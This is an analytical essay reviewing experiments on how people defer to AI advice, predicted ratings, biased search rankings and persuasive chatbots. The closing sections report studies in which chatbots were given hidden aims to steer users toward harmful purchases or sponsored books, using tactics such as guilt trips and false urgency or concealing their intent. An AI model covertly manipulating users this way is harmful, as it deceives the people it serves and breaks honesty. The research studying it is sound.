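The experts also discounted bad advice. When the AI was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, they gave it a weight of 0.74, and when it was further away, 0.30. Chance probably exaggerates the difference, since an expert whose first estimate was far off would tend to do better the second time anyway, and so end up closer to an AI that was right. Rosbach and colleagues take the 0.30 as a sign that experts could not fully disregard inaccurate suggestions, but giving some weight to a less accurate estimate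 can improve a judgement. If the truth is 50, the expert estimates 45 and the AI 57, moving 30% of the way towards the AI gives 48.6, which is closer to the truth than either.

There were 19 reversals with the timer and 19 without it. Time pressure did raise the weight people gave the AI's number, from 0.41 to 0.48. The wrong answers were also further from the truth, off by an average of 27.8 points with the timer and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with only 19 widely varying cases on each side, the difference in average error could easily be chance.

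More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The predicted difference between people with under five years of experience and people with over fifteen was about 0.18 on a reliance scale from 0 to 1. This is a rough estimate, because only two participants were in the least experienced group. Lower reliance is also not necessarily better, since Rosbach and colleagues note that experienced pathologists may ignore good advice too. Clinical experience is also different from training in AI, which other trials have given to physicians.

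### A chatbot that is right half the time

An answer that a language model explains in fluent prose might be harder to discount than a percentage next to an image. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which are built so that a wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

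Three experiments with 1,372 people in total used seven such puzzles. Most participants could consult a chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to each puzzle. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation. Participants did not have to consult it or follow its answer.

In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These results are the source of the widely quoted figures of plus 25 and minus 15 points, although the drop is closer to 14. Because chance determined whether the chatbot was right or wrong, its answers must have caused the difference between those two rates.

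Participants opened the chatbot for only about half of the puzzles, so these averages understate its effect on people who used it. If its presence made no difference to those who left it closed, a wrong answer lowered the accuracy of those who opened it by about 27 points.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of their own reasoning. In their experiments, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. That figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones that come to mind first. More than half of the answers from people without a chatbot were also wrong, and many were presumably the same mistake, so some people who followed the chatbot would have given that answer anyway. Shaw and Nave also did not observe how much scrutiny people gave the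 answers. Someone who thought hard about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, just like someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation.

Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. Some of this increase was justified, because people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, slightly more than people without it, even though it was wrong half the time. But their confidence rose about twice as much as their accuracy, and those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not clearly less confident.

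The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Time pressure lowered accuracy whether the chatbot was right, wrong or absent. Under the time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right and 12% when it was wrong.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and learned right after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without rewards or feedback. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents this as the more optimistic finding, and cites Nave's view that a good AI system should help users when it is right without harming them when it is wrong.

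The accuracy figures are less encouraging:

| Puzzles solved in the third experiment | No rewards or feedback | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Rewards and feedback helped people in every row, including the one without a chatbot. A wrong chatbot lowered people's scores by about 12 points without rewards and feedback and by about 19 points with them. The increase may be due to chance, because the figures without the chatbot come from a single puzzle per person, but there is no sign that the harm shrank. People apparently thought harder in general but did not become better protected against the chatbot. Shaw and Nave always combined the rewards with the feedback, so it is unclear from their experiment which of them mattered.

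People who said they trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test tended to follow them less, though not in every experiment. Both findings are correlations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of human-like AI, notes that Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like features cause people to defer. Everyone used the same sort of chatbot, so the results do not show whether an answer with no explanation or conversation would have misled fewer people.

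### Is it a mistake to follow a usually reliable tool?

Someone who solves 46% of these puzzles alone and believes that a chatbot solves 95% should follow it every time, unless she can tell which answers are wrong. Overriding it at random would mostly replace correct answers with her own less reliable ones. Participants had no reason to suspect that the researchers had secretly told the chatbot to be wrong half the time, and many will have known from experience that chatbots handle short puzzles well. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best policy where a system is statistically superior.

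This defence has a weakness, because the puzzles are easy to check. If the ball costs 10 cents and the bat a dollar more, together they cost $1.20, not the $1.10 the puzzle requires. It would be sensible to let the chatbot propose an answer and then spend a few seconds testing it. People who skipped the test may still have made a reasonable choice, since little depended on the answer, but skipping it would be hard to defend for something like a tax return.

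Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to rule out the defence by using a model that was almost always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say they did not know. The researchers chose details that few texts mention, so the model would invent an answer.

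In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated with model answers recorded in advance, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the later experiments, people with neither AI nor a reward for accuracy answered about 28% of the questions correctly. Those with AI answered about 9% correctly, even though they attempted more questions. Access to the model must therefore have led some people to answer incorrectly when they would otherwise have been right. Average confidence, measured in only one experiment, was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

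The results agree with Shaw and Nave's on both accuracy and confidence. Because the model, task and research team were different, the pattern is less likely to depend on trick puzzles. Showing people the answer automatically, as search engines increasingly do, had much the same effect as letting them ask for it.

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, but the participants did not know that the tool was unreliable. They answered only six questions, with no feedback, and could reasonably assume that an AI with broad information about films would also give the right colour for a uniform. Several leading models did answer most of the questions correctly when the researchers tested them. Some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so anyone who thought she was more likely right than wrong could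 expect to gain by answering. With AI, these participants rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100. Given what they believed, they were right to answer, and their mistake was believing that this model was reliable on such details.

Rewards had some effect. In the first experiment that used them, people consulted the model on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their accuracy with AI rose from 10% to 17%. The share of "I don't know" answers barely rose in that experiment, but it went from 1–2% to 7–8% in two later ones that reminded people of the stakes with every question. So at least some people had doubts about the model and acted on them only when a mistake cost money.

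*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that one reason people trust a chatbot on questions it cannot answer is that they take its success in one area as evidence of competence in others. This inference is often fair with humans, because the same abilities serve many tasks. Someone who can discuss a film's plot in detail has probably seen it, and may well remember what the actors wore. A language model can discuss the plot without having seen the film. The paper suggests that people should be less likely to make this mistake if they regard a model's success as competence at a specific task rather than a sign of general ability.

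If that is correct, knowing that a chatbot is not a mind could protect people in one respect, provided they also draw the right conclusion about what it can do. In Colombatto and colleagues' experiment, the people who followed ChatGPT most tended to be those who thought it intelligent, so believing that it has no feelings would not be enough. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest testing whether teaching people how and when language models fail makes them more willing to say that they do not know.

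### Correcting a machine's mistakes

Many people now have the job of finding errors in AI output. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Each figure was presented as what a company had emitted "according to the AI", and the company's own table was on the same screen. The researchers had written the figures by hand to control the errors. Each person checked ten figures, and the analysis used the last seven, of which four were wrong.

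Some participants only had to mark which of the AI's figures were wrong, while others also had to enter the correct ones. The second group flagged fewer figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this as evidence of automation bias, since people accepted more of the AI's errors when correcting them took effort. But the second group also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the first group). They seem to have become less inclined to object to anything. They may have just wanted to finish quickly, so the result doesn't necessarily show that they trusted the AI.

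Participants who had expressed a more favourable view of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more of its errors. Sceptics were more accurate overall, though they also raised more false alarms. Only 1,230 of the participants had taken the survey, and people who like AI may differ from sceptics in other ways. But Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers.

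For half of the participants, the first three figures were all wrong, but this had no clear effect on how they treated the rest. Nobody told them that the figures were wrong, and some will not have noticed, so the result does not show that people keep trusting a machine after watching it fail. A bonus for the most accurate tenth also had no clear effect. Shaw and Nave's participants, who did reject more wrong answers, had both a reward for every correct answer and immediate feedback.

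Difficulty probably explains more of the missed errors than deference does. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the accounting rules to spot. The experiment cannot show how much the AI label contributed, because every participant received suggestions and none saw the same suggestions credited to a person.

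Paid online workers may also take less care than people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed research on AI systems that explain their output and found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four studies without such evidence all had experts doing tasks that fitted their work, while five of the other nine used workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site who had no stake in the tasks or knowledge of them. The review suggests that much of the automation bias in earlier research may come from participants who had no incentive to check. Rosbach and colleagues' results fit this, since their experts reversed few correct judgements and gave bad advice much less weight than good advice. However, experts also know more, so the comparison does not separate the incentive to check from the ability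 to check.

### Opinions and moral judgements

Researchers can find out whether advice on a moral dilemma changes people's judgement and whether people notice its influence. They can't calculate how much weight the advice should get, because there is no agreed answer to compare it with.

In a 2023 experiment, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl gave people advice from ChatGPT on whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. An early version of ChatGPT had argued for both sides when the researchers asked it repeatedly, so some participants read advice in favour and others read advice against. Their judgements shifted towards the advice they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them. ChatGPT's inconsistency meant that its advice was little evidence of which side was right, but participants could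 not know about the inconsistency because each saw only one answer.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes similar underestimation in work by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot. Repeated exchanges with a slightly biased AI made people more biased over time, and they often did not realise how much it had affected them. Users may therefore misjudge whether a chatbot has swayed them, and someone who has adopted its view may sincerely report that she reached it herself.

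Wise and colleagues asked Americans whether the government should spend more or less on defence, on a scale from 1 to 8, before and after a conversation with a chatbot. Participants needed a basic knowledge of AI and knew they would talk to a chatbot. One version of the chatbot was neutral. The other two used the same accurate facts but appealed to different values, one to argue for lower spending and the other for higher. Compared with people who had the neutral version, people who talked to these two moved in the direction their chatbot favoured.

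About a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases, some by taking a more extreme position than before. Wise and colleagues regard this as a possible backfire effect, though they describe the experiment as exploratory. Of the 514 people they recruited, 178 dropped out or did not complete enough exchanges, leaving 336. If people who disliked their chatbot were more likely to leave, the results would overstate how persuasive the chatbots were.

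DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings about partisan bias produced similar resistance. But in an experiment by Fisher and colleagues, summarised by Wise and colleagues, politically biased language models changed people's opinions and how they divided a budget, even when the bias ran against their own party. People who knew more about AI were only slightly less affected, and noticing the bias helped little. The notice that halved persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment came before the conversation, whereas someone who notices a bias during a conversation may already have accepted some of the chatbot's points.

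Writing assistants that suggest how to continue a sentence can influence opinions without any conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which AI help with writing shifted both the opinions in people's texts and the opinions they held afterwards. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues reported such a shift in 2023, using an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side on whether social media is good for society. Later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others found similar shifts on other political issues. Neither warning people before the task that the assistant was biased nor explaining this afterwards clearly reduced the shift.

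Tomaino and Jung's idea that arguing strengthens people's own views suggests why warnings might fail with writing assistants. The user has no opponent to argue against, and when she accepts the assistant's suggestions, she adds reasons for the view they support to an essay she regards as her own. A warning can make her distrust the assistant, but she may not think to distrust a paragraph she has just written. Experimenters could test this by giving everyone the same warning, then having some people write with the biased suggestions and others only read them. If the explanation is right, the warning should protect the readers more than the writers.

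## Does knowing that a recommendation is computed free people from its influence?

Software can influence people without seeming like a person. When a film site predicts that a viewer will give a comedy 4.5 stars out of five, it displays only a number, and few people who see it imagine a mind behind it. Yet experiments have found that such predictions change how people rate what they have just watched and how much they will pay for a song. The order of search results, which looks even less like a mind, can change which candidate people prefer.

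### Predicted ratings and people's own ratings

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, had people re-rate films they had already rated. People who saw no prediction mostly repeated their earlier rating. When the researchers showed people a "prediction" one point above or below their earlier rating, their new ratings moved in that direction. Users could still detect systems that manipulated predictions.

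These people were remembering films, so the prediction may have filled gaps in their memory. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, ruled this out by collecting ratings straight after viewing. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Some read that a recommender system expected them to give it 4.5 stars or 1.5 stars, both numbers the researchers had invented. People who saw the high number before watching gave the episode 3.48 stars on average, compared with 2.78 for those who saw the low number and 3.22 for a group that saw no prediction.

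The number had about the same effect when it appeared after the episode, so it can't have worked only by changing how people experienced the show. It probably influenced them as they chose a rating.

A second experiment used a real recommender, trained on the tastes of the first group. Each of 197 people watched a show that was new to them, and the researchers raised some of the system's predictions by 1.5 stars and lowered others by the same amount. Ratings from people shown raised predictions and people shown lowered ones differed by about half a star, after adjusting for the system's true predictions. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings shifted roughly in proportion to how far the researchers had distorted the prediction.

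In the two television experiments, a three-star difference between predictions produced a difference of 0.5 to 0.7 stars between ratings, or about a sixth to a quarter as much. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study gave more weight, 0.44, to an AI's estimate of tumour cells. But they had a good reason to use the estimate, since the AI might have detected something they had missed. A viewer who has just watched an episode knows best whether she enjoyed it, so a prediction of her enjoyment gives her little new information.

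A viewer who knows that a predicted rating is computed may still be unsure how many stars match her enjoyment of a show. If she takes the prediction as a hint about how people use the scale, she can change her rating without changing her opinion of the show. An experiment that records only ratings can't distinguish a change in how she uses the scale from a change in her opinion.

### When the prediction looks unreliable

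In the first experiment, Adomavicius and colleagues also gave some people a weaker version of the message, which said that the system was in early development and its prediction was tentative. The gap between the high and low groups fell from 0.70 stars to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how reliable the system seems, and not only on the number it shows.

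The evidence for this is weak. Each group had about 30 people, and the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. Nearly all of the change also came from people who saw the high number, who gave 3.08 stars after the weaker message and 3.48 after the confident one. People who saw the low number gave 2.83 and 2.78, so a tentative low forecast seems to have worked about as well as a confident one.

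The weaker message also made the system sound merely unfinished. It did not reveal that the number was meaningless, whereas the number from Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune obviously was.

### Prices, displays and the ratings that come back

Recommendations also affect what people will pay. In the first of three experiments in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* (2018), participants named a price for digital songs after seeing star ratings that the researchers had assigned at random. They believed a system had calculated the ratings from their tastes, and they could listen to samples. According to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School of Management, each additional star raised the price people offered by 10 to 15%. A second experiment found similar effects when the researchers added errors to a real system's predictions. The three experiments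 had 169 participants in total, all college students, according to the researchers' summary, which Low (2018) reposted.

The results with songs make it harder to attribute all of a recommendation's influence to the way people use a rating scale, because a participant who sees four stars can copy the four into her own rating but not into a price.

Copying explains part of the effect on ratings. For *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), the same research team compared seven ways of displaying a prediction, hoping to find one that didn't bias people's ratings. Participants rated jokes, and the researchers raised some predictions by one star and lowered others by one. Ratings after raised and lowered predictions differed by 0.80 stars when the display showed a precise number, and by 0.45 when it had only two possible values. Graphical displays generally produced less bias than numerical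 ones, but none of the seven eliminated it.

A follow-up experiment varied how people saw the prediction and how they gave their answer. When the two formats matched (both numbers or both graphics), the gap was between 0.70 and 0.79 stars. When they differed, most of the gap remained, at between 0.49 and 0.55 stars. Adomavicius and colleagues take the drop as a sign that people carry the displayed value over to their own scale more easily when the two look alike.

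These shifts also affect the system, because it treats each rating as evidence of the person's taste. If a rating has moved towards the prediction, the system will look more accurate than it is, and its next recommendations will build on the error. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* proposes an algorithm to correct the ratings afterwards. That may improve later recommendations, but it doesn't help someone who has already paid too much for a song.

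Following ratings can still be a good policy for choosing something new. In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) ran a preregistered market experiment in which average ratings helped participants find better products and earn more when everyone had the same tastes. When tastes differed, the ratings left average earnings unchanged but shifted money towards whichever type of consumer the early ratings favoured. Knowing that software had calculated the average would not have helped the other consumers, who needed to know whose tastes it reflected.

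### Open and covert influence on votes and dates

A predicted rating is an open recommendation, since the user can see that she is getting advice. Software can also influence a choice without recommending anything. In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, Agudo and Matute (2021) compared the two approaches in four experiments with 441, 218, 280 and 400 people.

Participants first took a fake personality test, and all received the same vaguely worded report, which most rated as moderately to highly accurate. They then looked at photographs of eight invented politicians or eight potential dates and rated from 1 to 9 how willing they were to vote for each politician or message each date. In the open version, four of the photographs carried a badge that read "+90% compatibility". The covert version had no badges, but participants had already seen four of the faces four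 or five times earlier in the experiment. People tend to like things more after seeing them before, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect.

The table gives the advantage of the four favoured faces over the other four in standard deviations:

| Choice | Badge | Repeated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians, experiments 1 and 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Dates, experiment 3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Politicians, experiment 4 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
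| Dates, experiment 4 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

Agudo and Matute conclude that open recommendations work for politics and covert ones for dating, because only those combinations were statistically significant. But the differences in the table look like ones of degree. All eight figures are positive, and in the third experiment the badge and the repeated faces had the same effect on dating choices, though only the effect of the repeated faces was statistically significant. The badge's effect would also have been significant without the strict correction for multiple comparisons. The fourth experiment is better evidence that the domain matters, because the difference in pattern between politics and dating was itself significant there.

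Agudo and Matute speculate that people see dating as a matter of taste and voting as a more objective decision that an algorithm might help with. This resembles the machine heuristic. But no participants saw the same badge attributed to a friend or a human matchmaker, so the experiments can't show whether people followed it because it came from an algorithm.

Participants who trusted the personality test had a reason to follow the badge, since their only other information was a face they saw for a couple of seconds (or, in the third experiment, for as long as they liked). They had no such reason to prefer a face they had seen five times. The researchers did not try to hide the repetition, so the effect did not depend on people failing to notice it.

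### Search results in a biased order

The order in which information appears can also influence people, even when nothing is recommended. In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments in which they rearranged search results about election candidates. They named the resulting change in votes the search engine manipulation effect. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated one of the experiments and tested whether warnings would reduce the effect.

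The 3,600 participants, 86% of them in the United States, read short biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main rivals in Britain's 2015 election, and chose one. They then had up to 15 minutes with an imitation search engine, where everyone could open the same 30 real web pages, before choosing again. The pages that most favoured Cameron came first for a third of the participants, those that most favoured Miliband came first for another third, and the two kinds alternated for the rest.

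Without a warning, the number of people who chose the candidate favoured by their results rose by 39.0% from the number who supported that candidate at the start. Since about half of the participants in the two biased groups will have already supported the favoured candidate, the net gain was about 20 people in every 100.

A banner stating that the results were biased towards a named candidate reduced the increase to 22.1%. A second version also marked which candidate each result favoured, and reduced it to 13.8%. Only the alternating order eliminated the effect, which is close to true by definition, because an alternating list favours neither candidate.

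The two warnings seem to have worked in different ways. People who saw only the banner did not clearly change which pages they opened or how long they read them, but they shifted much less. They presumably took in much the same material and discounted it. People who saw every result marked also spent more time on the pages further down. But a person who knows that her results favour Cameron has still read mostly good things about him, and she can't fully correct for that without knowing what the pages about Miliband would have told her.

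People who noticed the bias without help were not protected. In the group without warnings, 8.1% wrote comments showing that they had spotted it, and the favoured candidate's support rose by 67.9% among them, compared with 36.8% among the others. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, note that the same pattern appeared in 2015 and suggest that people have too much faith in computer output. Another possible explanation is that someone who sees ten pages in a row praising one candidate concludes that he is the better one. People who read more of the results may also have been more likely both to notice the bias and to be convinced. Among people who saw the banner, those who showed awareness shifted slightly less than the rest, so describing the pattern as a bias may help.

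### From the laboratory to elections

According to *Reason*, Epstein told the US Congress that biased search results could shift undecided voters' preferences by up to 80% in some demographic groups. In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig says that figure came from looking through many overlapping subgroups in the 2015 data, where a few extreme values will turn up by chance.

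Her main objection is to the measure. Epstein and Robertson add up each candidate's gain in the group whose results favoured that candidate, then divide by the total number of supporters the favoured candidates had at the start. But a real search engine could favour only one of them. In one of the early experiments, the favoured candidate's support rose from 8 people to 22 in one group and from 23 to 24 in the other. The measure gives 15/31, or 48%, although the biased ranking did almost nothing for the second candidate. With three candidates, it can exceed 100%.

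The most realistic of the 2015 experiments took place in India shortly before a national election, with 2,150 voters who knew the three candidates. Zweig calculated that the biased results won the favoured candidate between 2% and 4% of all voters, which could decide a close election but is far less than 20% or 80%. The Daily Beast noted that all 60 comparisons in the original experiments went in the predicted direction, and asked how such large effects fit with elections being hard to swing. The smaller effect in India helps answer that question, since Americans choosing between foreign politicians have few opinions that a list of web pages would need to overcome.

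Later experiments by Epstein's group have the same limit. Epstein and Li tested three topics other than elections (artificial intelligence, fracking and whether people are born gay) on 1,137 Americans who had no strong views about them, and found increases of 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8%. They published the results in 2024, but collected the data on at least the first two topics in 2016. A 2025 paper, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, reports that repeated exposure to content with the same bias makes the shift larger. These experiments show what could happen if a search engine favoured a candidate, but they don't show that any real one does.

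Search engines have moved from lists towards single answers. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022), from the same line of research, tested biased answer boxes above search results and biased spoken answers from an imitation of Amazon's Alexa. The more detailed of the two warnings sent people further down the list of results, but it would not have that effect on a person who gets only one answer.

### Knowing that an algorithm ranks the feed

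Epstein and colleagues cite earlier research in which most Facebook users were unaware that software ranked their news feed. Awareness does not necessarily change what people do. *Constructing intimacy in algorithm mediated online dating*, a study of young Chinese adults, quotes a user who noticed that a dating app kept suggesting the same type of person. He deliberately liked other types to see whether the suggestions would change. He couldn't explain how the system worked, and he still chatted with whoever it recommended.

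He could at least run an experiment on his own feed. Most users have nothing to compare theirs with, because even if they know that software ranked the posts, they don't know which ones it left out.

Researchers have altered real social media feeds and measured the effects on users. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that showing Facebook and Instagram users their feeds in chronological order for three months around the 2020 US election reduced the time they spent on the platforms but did not detectably change their political attitudes. In a ten-day experiment on X, reported in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved posts expressing hostility to the other party up or down users' feeds. Users' feelings towards that party changed by about two points on a 100-point scale.

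In a 2026 paper on another experiment on X, Germain Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the ranking algorithm on made users' opinions on some issues more conservative, but switching it off did not move them back. Users had started following conservative activists whom the algorithm showed them, and kept following them afterwards. This may explain why Guess and colleagues found so little, since people who have used a ranked feed for years have already chosen whom to follow under its influence. They still follow those accounts after they learn about the algorithm, or even turn it off.

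### What depends on belief in the source

None of these effects seems to require an impression that the system has a mind, but some depend more than others on trusting it. People found repeated faces more attractive even though no source had made a claim they could believe or doubt. If they were told that an algorithm had chosen which faces to repeat, they would have a reason to correct their ratings, but they would have to guess by how much.

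Search order influences people through both trust and exposure. The banner reduced the shift by more than 40% but barely changed what people read, so much of the original effect probably came from people assuming that the top results deserved their rank. Some of the rest came from the reading itself. Trust and exposure may also both contribute to the effect of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot, which was half as large among people who knew its purpose.

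The compatibility badge presumably worked because people believed the personality test, but Agudo and Matute had no group that saw the badge and distrusted it. Predicted ratings are the least clear case. Part of their effect comes from people carrying a number over to a similar scale, which may not require trust, and the evidence that an unreliable system has less influence comes from a few small groups. Researchers could show everyone the same 4.5 stars after an episode, telling one group that the rating came from a well-tested recommender, a second that it came from an unfinished one, and a third that it came from a random number generator. If the third group's ratings rose as much as the first's, telling people how a recommendation was made would do little to protect their ratings from its influence.

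## Do users notice when a chatbot is working for someone else?

Users who distrust a chatbot's advice can't ignore it as easily as viewers can ignore a predicted rating, because the chatbot also describes the options and may be working for whoever sells one of them. Since 2024, researchers have built chatbots with hidden aims and counted how many users followed the chatbots' advice and how many noticed the aims. The share who noticed depends heavily on how the researchers asked, and many of those who noticed followed the advice anyway.

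### Hidden aims, with and without tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people advice from GPT-4o on three invented situations. Some participants dealt with purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, and others with personal troubles, such as a quarrel with a close friend or criticism at work. The researchers designed four options for each situation, one to be best and three to be harmful. The harmful purchases included a suspiciously cheap product available only for pre-order and a low-priced one with recurring fees. The harmful responses to personal troubles were withdrawing, venting without trying to solve the problem, and blaming oneself. Participants rated the options from 1 to 10, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

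The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to give unbiased help. They gave a second version a hidden aim, with 100 points for moving the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the others, and none for the best. A third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, such as charm, guilt trips and false urgency.

With the hidden aim alone, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of financial decisions and 42% of emotional ones, compared with 28% and 13% with the neutral version. The paper's abstract gives the neutral financial figure as 36%, which would narrow the gap but leave most of it. The neutral version also moved people to the best option in about three decisions out of ten, while the hidden-aim version did so in 5% of financial decisions and 12% of emotional ones. People who talked to the hidden-aim version ended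 up rating the secretly favoured option about half a standard deviation higher than the neutral group did, and the best option about 0.6 lower.

Adding the list of tactics made almost no difference to the switches, which came to 60% and 42%. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to cause harm and that manipulators need no special expertise. But even the version without the list had instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. It also had each participant's personality scores, and had presumably picked up most of the tactics in training. The listed tactics may also have revealed the chatbot's hidden aim to some users. In the financial scenarios, 29% of those who talked to the version with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, against 13% for the version without it. With only about 39 people in each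 group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

More participants probably noticed a motive than these percentages show, because nobody asked them whether the chatbot had one. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than one in ten mentioned a motive. Large majorities in both domains called the manipulative versions helpful.

The situations made participants less likely than usual to resist. They were choosing among unbranded products for an imaginary user and spending none of their own money. A person buying a real weight-loss medicine might look for reviews before trusting a chatbot that recommended a product with hardly any.

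### A bookseller's assistant

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) is often cited as proof that chatbots can steer shoppers unnoticed, partly because of its title. In the experiment, 528 people in the UK spent ten minutes asking a GPT-4 assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, then said which they would buy. The assistant was instructed to favour one of the books subtly without lying. Switching which book it favoured changed the choices of about 36% of participants. The experiment had no neutral version, so this figure combines the effects of pushes in both directions, and either push alone would have moved fewer people.

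Afterwards, 61% of participants said that the assistant had tried to influence them, and nearly all of these named the right book. They were well prepared to notice, because the instructions had explained that the assistant acted for an imaginary seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and a correct answer about the steering could earn them £2. They lacked only the name of the book. The steering still worked on those who identified it, though perhaps less well than on the rest. Some may have recognised it only when asked, after they had chosen.

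Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, made the task much more like real shopping. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US to pick a book to keep from a catalogue of about 5,500. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

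| What participants used | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero, which accounts for most of the low scores. Only 22% of people who talked to the openly enthusiastic sales chatbot, and 15% of those who talked to the covert one, reported any bias. Among those in the first group who did, 80% could identify the right book.

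Moving from a search page to a conversation made little difference until the models were instructed to persuade. They then wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, praised it more warmly and tied it to the reader's tastes. They rarely made things up. Success was most strongly correlated with describing the other books flatly or with many caveats. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own methods in each conversation. It would explain why few people noticed, since readers can take a dull description to mean that the book itself is dull.

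Hiding its aim halved the chatbot's influence, measured above the 20% expected by chance. To appear impartial, a model has to describe the other books more fairly, and readers then choose them more often.

### Labels, and what people do when they find out

The experiment included a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and labels showing which ones. With these in place, the share of people who picked a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 points, which could be chance. The data are compatible with anything from a slight rise to a fall of about 12 points, so labels might have removed up to 30% of the chatbot's influence but probably not half. This comparison is also less reliable than the others because the two groups took part in separate recruitment rounds two weeks apart.

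This is puzzling because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's statement of purpose halved persuasion on political questions. Salvi and colleagues suggest that shoppers noticed the label but didn't connect it to the chatbot's arguments. Their lack of counterarguments may matter more. A participant with a view on rent policy can produce objections when she learns that the chatbot is meant to change her view. A reader choosing among five unfamiliar thrillers can discount the praise for the sponsored one but, as with biased search results, still doesn't know what she has missed about the others. She may also see no reason to avoid a book because somebody paid to promote it.

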